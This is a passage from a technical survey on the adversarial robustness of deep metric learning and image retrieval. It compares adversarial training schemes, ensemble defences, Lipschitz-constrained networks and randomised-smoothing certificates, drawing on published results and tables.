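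These figures show that the predictions are fragile but not how the fragility relates to the margin. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) measures how far an attack can move an embedding, which can be compared with the margin directly. Its networks also have unit-length embeddings, and they are trained to place $x_l$ at least 0.2 farther from $x_i$ than $x_j$ is. By the triangle inequality, an attacker has to move the embedding of $x_i$ by at least 0.1 to change which of the two is nearer in a triplet that just meets this margin. On the bird images, perturbations of 8/255 could move an embedding by 1.76, where the largest possible distance is 2. The margin therefore covers only a small part of the possible movement.

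*Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial changes can spoil retrieval without moving the embedding far. This fits the geometry, since a short move in the right direction is enough when two neighbours are almost equally close.

Testing with random noise is again a poor substitute for testing with an attack. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) describes a retrieval method that handled Gaussian noise and brightness changes better than other distance-based methods. Under adversarial perturbations, it and the methods it was compared with all failed to retrieve the correct neighbours.

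In retrieval, an attacker can usually change only the query, because the stored images are fixed. Clustering compares new images with one another, so Ke points out that an attacker may alter both images in every pair. Each distance can then change by twice as much, which halves the radius that the Lipschitz bound guarantees to $(D_l-D_j)/4K$.

Ke measured clustering by normalised mutual information, which is 100 when the clusters match the true classes exactly. Under attack, this score fell from 60.0 to 31.0 on birds, but only from 86.9 to 82.5 on clothing. The small drop on clothing is weak evidence of robustness, because that test has almost 4,000 classes with fewer than four images each, and with so many small clusters even a random grouping scores highly. The F1 score, which is based on whether pairs of images are grouped correctly, fell from 15.0 to 3.4 on the same data.

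### Which of the three points to perturb

A triplet loss depends on three inputs, unlike a classifier's loss, which depends on one. Perturbing the whole training set at once would match the definition of the problem most closely, but Panum and colleagues rule it out because it takes too much computation. They instead perturb only $x_j$ in each triplet, out of concern that changing the distances to different-class points can make training unstable if those distances become too small.

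Perturbing only $x_j$ during training does not cover attacks that alter the query $x_i$. Moving $x_j$ changes only its own distance to $x_i$, so the order of the neighbours is guaranteed to hold up to a radius of $(D_l-D_j)/K$. Moving $x_i$ changes both distances, which halves the guaranteed radius. The network is therefore trained against a milder change than an attack on the query can produce.

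The training still helps considerably. With the triplet loss and changes of up to 0.01, R@1 under attack rose from 4.0% to 16.9% on birds, from 0.7% to 36.2% on cars and from 0.2% to 39.3% on products. The contrastive loss, which works on pairs, did better on products, where R@1 rose from 0.7% to 53.6%. On unaltered images, the triplet network lost 2.1 points on cars, 5.9 on birds and 5.6 on products, so Panum and colleagues' description of this accuracy as largely unaffected is fair for cars but less so for the other two. Their test attack took only five steps, so a longer search might find more errors.

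Other methods perturb different points. The defence in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) trains on images whose embeddings an attack has moved as far as possible from their original positions. It reduced this maximum movement to nearly zero, but the network was still not immune to attack. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) introduced the anti-collapse triplet, which leaves $x_i$ unchanged and perturbs $x_j$ and $x_l$ until their embeddings almost coincide. The triplet loss then trains the network to separate them again.

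### Why the hardest perturbations collapse the embedding

Standard adversarial training would perturb all three points to make the triplet loss as large as possible. With embeddings this tends to fail, because the network finds a useless solution. Write the triplet loss with unsquared distances as $[H+\alpha]_+$, where

$$H=D_j-D_l$$

is what Zhou and Patel call the hardness of the triplet. For unit-length embeddings, $H$ lies between −2 and 2.

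Suppose that $\alpha=0.2$ and that the attack can raise $H$ to 1 on every triplet, so the loss is 1.2. If the network instead sends every image to the same point, all distances are zero, no perturbation can change them, and the loss is 0.2. Collapse therefore cuts the loss to a sixth of its value, even though the collapsed network cannot tell any two images apart.

The anti-collapse triplet avoids this trap by stopping where the two embeddings meet. At that point $H$ is zero and the loss is $\alpha$, no higher than in a collapsed network. Zhou and Patel found the method inefficient, however, because it needs many attack steps to bring the embeddings together. They replace it with a target hardness $H^*$, and perturb the triplet to minimise

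$$\big(\max(0,\,H^*-H)\big)^2 .$$

The perturbation raises $H$ until $H$ reaches the target. A target of 2 gives standard adversarial training, and a target equal to the triplet's initial hardness gives ordinary training.

Several fixed or sampled targets caused a collapse. With a constant target of zero, R@1 on birds fell to 0.8%. Targets between $-\alpha$ and 0 worked better. Triplets with these targets have $x_l$ farther away than $x_j$ by less than the full margin, so the loss stays below its collapsed value.

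The final method adjusts the target during training. With the published settings, Zhou and Patel's formula reduces to

$$H^*=-\min(\ell,\alpha),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss in the previous iteration. Early in training $\ell$ is large, so the target is −0.2 and the perturbations are mild. When the loss has fallen to 0.05, the target is −0.05 and the perturbations are stronger. If every perturbation reached its target exactly, the next loss would be $0.2-\ell$, which equals $\ell$ at 0.1. This may explain why Zhou and Patel saw training settle near half the margin, which they put down to optimisation difficulty.

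They also add an intra-class term. If $x_i'$ is the perturbed version of $x_i$, the term is

$$\lambda\big[\|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x_i')\|_2-\|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x_j)\|_2\big]_+ .$$

The term requires an image to stay closer to its own perturbed copy than to another image of the same class. The triplet loss does not enforce this, because it compares classes and does not constrain the order within a class. The term improved the overall robustness score on birds and cars but not on products, and Zhou and Patel acknowledge that it increases the tendency to collapse.

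That overall score, a composite of ten attack measurements, is only meaningful alongside accuracy on unaltered images, because a useless network can score nearly as high as a working one. On birds, the collapsed network, with an R@1 of 0.8%, scored 29.7 out of 100. The network trained with Zhou and Patel's gradual schedule and the same number of attack steps scored 32.4.

### How much accuracy the defences recover

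One attack from the composite is easier to interpret. It moves the embedding of each test image as far as possible from its original position. R@1 in per cent, before and after this attack at 8/255, was:

| Training | Birds | Cars | Products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 53.9 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 0.0 | 62.9 / 0.0 |
| Anti-collapse triplet | 27.5 / 11.1 | 43.4 / 16.3 | 47.5 / 21.2 |
| Zhou and Patel's full method | 34.9 / 17.9 | 60.2 / 30.3 | 46.8 / 39.1 |

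On products, the full method loses 16 points of accuracy on unaltered images but keeps most of the remaining accuracy under attack. On cars, it loses only 2.3 points on unaltered images, but the attack halves its accuracy. On birds, it has the largest loss on unaltered images, 19 points, and the lowest accuracy under attack of the three datasets. Zhou and Patel attribute much of the method's accuracy on unaltered images to how they sample triplets, though the anti-collapse method was less robust with the same sampling.

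Ke splits the training set into equal parts and trains several networks together, leaving out a different part for each so that they learn somewhat different features. For the adversarial half of the loss, the attack targets all the networks at once, and each network trains on the resulting images. At test time, the networks vote on the label.

On birds, R@1 under attack rose from 7.2% without a defence to 18.0% with ordinary adversarial training and 24.0% with the ensemble. On cars the figures were 5.5%, 14.2% and 22.8%, and on clothing 16.3%, 38.1% and 43.2%. On unaltered images, the ensemble's R@1 fell by 0.5 points for birds and 2.3 for clothing, but rose by 3.3 for cars. Clustering under attack improved much less, with the F1 score on birds rising from 1.7 to 4.8, compared with 22.7 for the undefended network on unaltered images.

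In an ablation on bird images, three networks trained individually reached 17.9% under attack. Joint training against shared adversarial images raised this to 21.5%, and splitting the data added the last 2.5 points. The method's gain may be overstated, because Ke chose voting partly to deny attackers a gradient, and the tests used only a gradient-based attack. Some of the gain is probably real, since each network on its own also beat the other defences.

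For large pretrained models, it helps to keep the embedding near its original position. Kira and colleagues perturb the query and train it to stay closer to the farthest same-class image in the batch than to any other place. They add an anchor,

$$\|\varphi(x_i')-\varphi_0(x_i)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\varphi_0$ is the original model, which they keep frozen. A collapsed network could not make this term small for all images, because $\varphi_0$ sends them to different points. The means over the four test sets, as R@1 in per cent, were:

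| Model | Training | Unaltered | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperVLAD | Original | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Plain adversarial training | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| | With anchor | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| BoQ | Original | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Plain adversarial training | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| | With anchor | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

Adding the anchor preserves about ten points on unaltered images but loses six to nine at the larger perturbation. These are means, and the results vary widely between places. On street views of Pittsburgh, the anchored SuperVLAD lost 1.6 points on unaltered images and kept 76.4% at 2/255. On Nordland, a railway line filmed in different seasons, it lost 17 points on unaltered images and kept 24.7% at 2/255 and only 3.7% at 4/255. Kira and colleagues had set a five-point limit on the loss on unaltered images, but they enforced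 it on validation images from other cities, and it did not hold under a change of season.

Running the attack with five times as many steps, or with several restarts, did not lower the anchored SuperVLAD's accuracy any further. Its robustness is therefore less likely to be due to a weak attack, although Kira and colleagues did not test any gradient-free attacks.

Another option is to start from a robust pretrained network. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares ordinary and robust versions of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Under attack, the ordinary version's retrieval precision was close to zero. The robust versions did significantly better, and their precision on unaltered images was only slightly lower than the ordinary version's.

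### Pushing classes apart as a defence

Two defences relied on the idea that if a classifier's features lie in well-separated groups, an attacker must move an image farther to change its predicted class. Mustafa and co-authors (2019) drew the hidden features of each class together and pushed the classes apart. Pang and co-authors (2020) proposed the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which fixes one centre per class, as far from the others as possible, and trains the network to map each image to its class's centre.

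Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, instead apply the separation to attacked images. They perturb $x_i$ with an ordinary attack on the classifier and add a triplet loss on the layer before the output. $x_j$ is a random unaltered image of the same class, and $x_l$ is the nearest different-class image in a small batch. Using the nearest $x_l$ rather than a random one raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 45.6% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

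*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested these defences with AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts a prediction as robust only if all four fail. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with perturbations of up to 8/255. It includes the standard adversarial training of Madry and co-authors for comparison.

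| Defence | Unaltered | Attacked, as first reported | Attacked, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated features (Mustafa) | 89.2 | 32.3 | 0.3 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss (Pang) | 93.5 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss with adversarial training (Pang) | 80.9 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Triplet loss on attacked images (Mao) | 86.2 | 50.0 | 47.4 |
| MMA training (Ding) | 84.4 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| Standard adversarial training (Madry) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |

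The Max-Mahalanobis network without adversarial training shows how the first evaluations could be so wrong. It still classified 89.5% of images correctly under one of the four attacks, but two others reduced its accuracy to zero. The attack that left accuracy at 89.5% follows the gradient of the usual classification loss, which can be almost flat around an image even when the boundary is close, as in the step-function example. Tramèr and co-authors also broke this defence and twelve others in 2020, using attacks adapted to each one.

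AutoAttack was equally damaging to an earlier ensemble defence by Pang and co-authors, which trained three networks to give different wrong answers. With changes of up to 0.02, the defence's accuracy fell from a reported 34.0% to 1.0%. Ke's ensemble, unlike Pang's, is trained on attacked images, but it has not yet had a comparable test.

Separating the features of unaltered images thus gave almost no protection. This fits the Lipschitz bound, since separation alone does not limit $K$. Adding the Max-Mahalanobis loss to adversarial training also gave no visible gain, although that network was much smaller than the one with standard adversarial training.

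Mao and colleagues' result held up better under AutoAttack. Their network, which has the same architecture as the standard one, led it by 4.8 points in their own strongest test and by 3.4 under AutoAttack. Their method also improved accuracy when they classified attacked images by a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours in the feature space, reaching 51.7% compared with 47.5% for standard adversarial training.

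## Can a deep embedding be given a certificate?

A deep embedding can be certified in three main ways. A classifier can compare inputs with prototypes under a fixed distance, so that no trained network stretches the perturbation. It can also use a network that cannot stretch distances by more than a known factor, or average the embedding over many noisy copies of the input. All three have produced proofs, but the certified radii for image retrieval are still very small.

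### Comparing inputs with prototypes under a fixed distance

A nearest-prototype classifier gives an input $x_i$ the label of the closest of its learned reference points. Write $w_j$ for the closest prototype of the right class and $w_l$ for the closest one of any other class. The hypothesis margin is

$$\tfrac12\big[d(x_i,w_l)-d(x_i,w_j)\big].$$

Crammer and co-authors introduced this margin in 2002 to bound the error of such classifiers on new data. In 2020 Saralajew and co-authors showed that it is also a robustness certificate. If $d$ compares the raw inputs, the certificate is the earlier Lipschitz bound with $K=1$, so no perturbation shorter than the margin can change the label. According to Khan and colleagues, certifying a whole test set this way takes about as long as randomised smoothing takes for one small photograph.

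The hypothesis margin can be far below the true radius. Take $x_i=(0,0)$, $w_j=(0,10)$ and $w_l=(2,10)$. The boundary is the vertical line at 1, so the adversarial margin is 1. But the two distances are 10 and 10.2, and half their difference is only 0.1. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein therefore use the exact distance to the boundary between two prototypes:

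$$\rho=\frac{\|x_i-w_l\|_2^2-\|x_i-w_j\|_2^2}{2\,\|w_l-w_j\|_2}.$$

This is the single-triplet formula with $M$ equal to the identity and prototypes in place of stored examples. They combine these distances over all the prototypes, as in the one-neighbour case of Theorem 1. They also rule out perturbations that would push a pixel below 0 or above 1. For their MNIST classifier, the hypothesis margin averaged 0.39 and the formula's bound averaged 1.86. Including the pixel limits raised the average bound to 1.96, compared with an exact average radius of 1.99. Computing the bounds for the full test set took 33 seconds.

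Because the bound is so cheap, Voráček and Hein can train the prototypes on it. They maximise the average of

$$\min\{\rho(x_i),\,R\},$$

where $\rho(x_i)$ is the bound for the whole classifier at $x_i$, with a negative sign if the classifier gets $x_i$ wrong, and $R$ is a cap. ARML's loss keeps falling when a point that is already safe gets an even larger margin. Here, margin above $R$ has no effect, so training concentrates on the points that fall short.

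The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, the percentage of test images that the classifier provably gets right under every perturbation up to the given ℓ2 radius. All the results date from 2022 or earlier.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Radius 1.5 | Radius 1.58 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes trained on the bound | 97.3 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
| Generalised LVQ (Saralajew) | 95.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
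| One nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| Best network with a deterministic proof | 97.0 | – | 62.8 | – |
| Randomised smoothing, less noise | 98.7 | 81.8 | – | 0 |
| Randomised smoothing, more noise | 93.7 | 62.7 | – | 44.9 |

Generalised learning vector quantisation (GLVQ) is a standard way to train prototypes. Saralajew and co-authors used the hypothesis margin to certify their GLVQ classifier at radius 1.58, and could certify only 34.4% of images. The exact calculation certifies 67.1% for the same classifier, so most of its apparent weakness came from the proof method. The best network may also be more robust than its certificate shows, since it still classified 81.9% of images correctly under attack at that radius.

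Learning prototypes seems to help much more on MNIST than learning a metric. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ARML with one neighbour was right on 24.3% of images at radius 2.0, less than half the figure for the trained prototypes. The test conditions differed slightly, but plain nearest neighbours scored 21.2% in those tests and 23.7% in the prototype tests, so the conditions explain little of the gap. A learned metric can only rotate each boundary about a fixed midpoint, whereas learned prototypes can also move the midpoint.

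Comparing raw pixels works for digits but not for photographs. On CIFAR-10, GLVQ with Euclidean distance classified 48.6% of unaltered images correctly. Voráček and Hein therefore switched to the perceptual distance LPIPS, which passes the two images being compared through a fixed network, normalises the outputs of several layers and takes the Euclidean distance between them. With LPIPS, the classifier classified 80.3% of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 40.5%. A network that earlier researchers had trained adversarially against LPIPS perturbations classified only 9.8% correctly under attack.

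This certificate covers every image within a certain LPIPS distance of the original but gives no radius in pixels. When Voráček and Hein attacked the pixels directly, accuracy fell to 49% for changes of up to 1/255, 2% for 4/255 and zero for 8/255. An attack on a certified image can succeed only by moving it beyond the certified LPIPS distance, so changes that people can barely see must have produced large LPIPS distances. This happens because the fixed network is itself steep, so it can turn a small change in pixels into a large change in the features where the certificate measures distance.

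### Limiting how far the network can stretch

A safe radius in the feature space has to be divided by the network's Lipschitz constant $K$, so Khan and colleagues try to keep $K$ small with a penalty. For each training image $x_i$ they draw one noisy copy $x_i'$ and add the term

$$\big[\,\|\varphi(x_i)-\varphi(x_i')\|_2^2-K^2\,\|x_i-x_i'\|_2^2\,\big]_+$$

to the classification loss, with a target of $K=0.032$. This needs one extra forward pass per batch and no attack, so it is much cheaper than adversarial training.

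They train the network with a linear output layer and then freeze it. On the frozen embedding they fit two other "heads", or final classifiers. One is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest margin between classes. The other is GLVQ with one prototype per class. Each prototype remains an image, which the network embeds like any other input. The third data set, Imagenette, has photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Accuracy on unaltered images, in per cent, was:

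| Head | Penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | no | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
| SVM | no | 98.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| GLVQ | no | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Linear | yes | 98.4 | 76.3 | 65.2 |
| SVM | yes | 98.5 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| GLVQ | yes | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 |

On MNIST, the penalty clearly improves robustness without reducing accuracy on unperturbed images. Under a multi-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy, while all three models without it fell to nearly zero. A second attack searched for the smallest change that would fool each model. For GLVQ, the average ℓ2 length of that change was 2.93 with the penalty and 1.57 without it. For the linear and SVM heads, the average rose from 0.91 to 1.79.

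Results were weaker on the photographs. On CIFAR-10, GLVQ with the penalty was the most accurate model under gradient attacks, but the smallest successful change averaged 0.194 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette, the penalty raised that average from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within one standard deviation. The SVM with the penalty did best there under the multi-step attack. For the linear and SVM heads on these two data sets, Khan and colleagues report clear gains at small perturbations in their results, but no gains in their discussion. They conclude that the choice of head mattered more than the penalty.

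They also measured how often the network broke the limit on the noisy pairs used in training:

| Data set | Penalty weight | Pairs over the limit (%) | Mean stretch | Accuracy, unaltered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 10 | 25 | 0.028 | 98.3 |
| | 100 | 4 | 0.021 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95 | 0.081 | 75.5 |
| | 100 | 40 | 0.034 | 67.0 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55 | 0.041 | 66.5 |
| | 100 | 13 | 0.023 | 30.7 |

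The main experiments used a weight of 10. A weight of 100 reduces the violations but makes the Imagenette model nearly useless.

Even a violation rate of zero would not prove that the limit holds, because the check uses random noise, while an adversary can choose the direction that the network stretches most. A linear map from 784 pixels to 16 features, the sizes used for MNIST, stretches its worst direction 7 to 28 times as much as a typical random one. A mean stretch of 0.028 would then put $K$ at 0.2 or more, about six times the target. This is only a rough guide, because the network isn't linear. The same caution applies to their finding that a target above about 0.7 has no effect. They infer that ordinary training never stretches distances by more than about 0.7, but they checked only random directions.

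Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness they report is "empirical rather than certified". Their tests used one random start per attack, and AutoAttack might give lower figures. In early experiments, their attack targeted the penalty term as well as the label, which made the model look much more robust than it was.

On MNIST, existing proofs give better results than this measurement. Voráček and Hein certified 78.7% of test digits against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, using prototypes and measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel.

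A network can also be built to stay within the limit. If no layer can lengthen the difference between two inputs, the whole network can't either, so $K$ is at most 1. Orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect vectors, have this property. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the network's matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features, which do not lengthen differences. Its largest models have one to two billion parameters and, on ImageNet, raise certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. As Brau and colleagues point out, computing a certificate with such a network takes only one forward pass.

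Other methods train a more conventional network and prove a bound on its $K$. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) lowered the proved bound on MNIST from 140.6 to 10.3, while accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.8%. If the feature-space margin stayed the same, the certified radius would be almost 14 times as large. But the constraint probably shrinks the margin too, which would make the real gain smaller.

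### Averaging the embedding over noise

Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best certified results for ℓ2 perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). For an ordinary classifier, smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If that class is predicted for a fraction $p > 1/2$ of the copies, the certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

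An embedding is a vector, so there are no votes to count. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, average the vectors instead:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[\varphi(x+z)\big].$$

Moving $x$ by a small distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so their averages cannot differ much, however steep $\varphi$ is. For unit-length embeddings, Wu and colleagues prove that $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most

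$$K=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\approx\frac{0.80}{\sigma}.$$

A slightly tighter version of the same argument gives the certified radius

$$r=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac12+\frac{D_l-D_j}{8}\Big),$$

where $D_l$ and $D_j$ are the distances from $g(x_i)$ to the nearest smoothed embedding of another class and of its own class. With $\sigma=1$ and a difference of 0.2 between them, the radius is 0.125.

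The difference cannot exceed 2, so the radius cannot exceed $1.35\sigma$. Wu and colleagues tested values of $\sigma$ up to 1 on colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so their largest possible certified radius is 1.35. Changing every colour value in such an image by 1/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.52. The certificate therefore does not cover the changes of 1/255 that reduced the place-recognition models' scores to zero in Kira and colleagues' tests.

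Raising $\sigma$ further makes the image hard to recognise. At $\sigma=1$, the noise vector is about as long as the difference between an all-black image and an all-white one. Training the network on noisy images improved the certified results at every noise level. On product photographs, a small $\sigma$ certified many images at small radii but none at large radii. A large $\sigma$ certified some images at larger radii, but retrieval was less accurate at small radii.

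No one can compute the average exactly, so the certificate also has to allow for sampling error. With $n$ noisy copies, $h$ feature dimensions and a failure probability of $\beta$, Wu and colleagues subtract

$$4\sqrt{\frac{8\ln\!\big(4(h+1)/\beta\big)}{3n}}$$

from the measured $D_l-D_j$. Their settings were 100,000 copies, 128 dimensions and a failure probability of 1%, which makes the correction 0.068. About 4% of the correctly retrieved images then have too small a difference to certify. With 10,000 copies the correction is 0.215, and 14% are lost.

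The printed proof has a small gap because it allows for sampling error only at the same-class image that appears closest, and which image appears closest depends on the same random sample. Allowing for error at every same-class image closes the gap. For the bird photographs, with about 59 images per species, this raises the correction from 0.068 to about 0.080.

The sampling takes about three minutes per image on one GPU, and the stored images need it as well as the query. Processing the roughly 5,900 bird photographs in the test set would take twelve days, although the system can reuse their embeddings for every later query.

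*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* proves the same Lipschitz constant for classifiers that compare an embedding with the average embedding of each class. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the closest and second-closest class averages to $g(x)$. The certified radius is $\gamma/K$, where $\gamma$ is the distance from $g(x)$ to the boundary between $c_1$ and $c_2$. The formula for the boundary between two prototypes gives $\gamma$ when $g(x)$ replaces $x_i$, $c_1$ replaces $w_j$ and $c_2$ replaces $w_l$.

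Two details of this certificate need correcting. First, the published theorem and algorithm square the formula's denominator, but the paper's derivation does not. If the code also squares it, the certified radius doubles when $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 0.5 apart. Second, the boundary with the second-closest class average is not always the nearest one. The tests used five classes, so a valid certificate has to take the smallest $\gamma$ over the other four classes.

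Pautov and colleagues used smaller images and a smaller network, so processing 100,000 copies took only about five seconds. They started with 1,000 copies and added more until one class average was clearly the closest. For 1.2% to 3.8% of test images, depending on the data set and settings, even 500,000 copies were not enough, and the classifier gave no answer.

### Certificates for image–text retrieval

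Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, apply smoothing to large image–text networks such as CLIP and SigLIP 2, which embed pictures and captions in the same space. They bound the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Let $S$ be the average of $(1+\cos)/2$ between the original embedding and those of its noisy copies. After any perturbation of length $r$ for which the bound below is positive, the smoothed embedding still has a cosine similarity to the original of at least

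$$2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-r/\sigma\big)-1 .$$

For retrieval, let $\gamma^*$ be the highest cosine similarity between the original embedding and any vector at which another caption ties with the best one. The best caption stays the same within the radius

$$r=\sigma\Big[\Phi^{-1}(S)-\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1+\gamma^*}{2}\Big)\Big].$$

This radius is not capped at $1.35\sigma$, because $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ grows without limit as $S$ approaches 1. In practice, networks trained on clean pictures have a low $S$. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that smoothing CLIP directly raised its average robust accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4.0% to only 24.7%. Xia and colleagues put a small denoising network before the frozen encoder and a correction module after it. With these additions, at $\sigma=0.5$, CLIP's cosine similarity provably stays above 0.5 within an average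 radius of 0.455, up from 0.101.

With 10,000 noisy copies per image, the certified accuracies in per cent were:

| Task | Network | Unaltered | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 ImageNet classes, σ = 0.5 | CLIP | 95.9 | 86.7 | 79.0 | 72.6 |
| | SigLIP 2 | 97.7 | 91.3 | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Caption retrieval, σ = 0.25 | CLIP | 56.1 | 45.2 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| | SigLIP 2 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 20.6 | 16.0 |

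The ImageNet figures are for 50 of the usual 1,000 classes, and the added modules were trained on the same 50, so these figures are not comparable with results on the full data set.

Retrieval is much harder to certify because many captions are nearly right. Suppose two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the picture's similarities to them differ by 0.05. Then $\gamma^*$ is at least 0.997, so the certified radius can be positive only if the noisy copies have an average cosine similarity to the original above 0.997.

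The retrieval figures at radius 0.5, 9.3% and 16.0%, are therefore surprisingly high. Xia and colleagues used the same noise and modules on ImageNet images, and could guarantee a cosine similarity of even 0.5 at that radius for almost none of them. The results don't contradict each other, because the images are different, but the retrieval figures need checking.

Smoothing also works for perceptual hashes, which are compact fingerprints used to find copies of a known image. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses it to certify that a slightly altered copy will still match. A match is a yes-or-no decision, so the radius is again $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The owner can also imperceptibly alter the registered image before publication so that later copies match more securely. This moves the stored point $x_j$ instead of the boundary.

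All these methods still require a lot of computation. *RRISE* (2026) reports that computing the standard smoothing certificate for 50,000 ImageNet pictures takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It trains a second network to predict the outcome of the sampling, and calibrates the predictions so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability.

### Which of these methods penalise nearby adversarial points?

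The certified prototype classifier is trained directly on a capped lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial point. The penalty of Khan and colleagues limits only stretching. A network that maps every image to the same point would satisfy it perfectly, and only the classification loss prevents this. Smoothing also limits stretching, by averaging. Wu and colleagues train the underlying network with an ordinary margin loss on noisy images, and the modules of Xia and colleagues make the embedding steadier under noise without pushing different classes apart.

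However, if a network has a known $K$ by construction, an ordinary margin loss also penalises nearby adversarial points. Suppose $K$ is at most 1 and the triplet loss uses unsquared distances with a margin of $\alpha$. If the loss at a training point is zero for its nearest same-class neighbour and every impostor, then $D_l-D_j$ is at least $\alpha$ and the certified radius is at least $\alpha/2$, in the units of the input. An unconstrained network can meet a larger $\alpha$ by becoming steeper, but a network with $K$ at most 1 can meet it only if the boundary is farther from the training point. Such a network also cannot place two embeddings farther apart than their inputs, so no training method can meet an $\alpha$ larger than the distance from $x_i$ to the nearest impostor.
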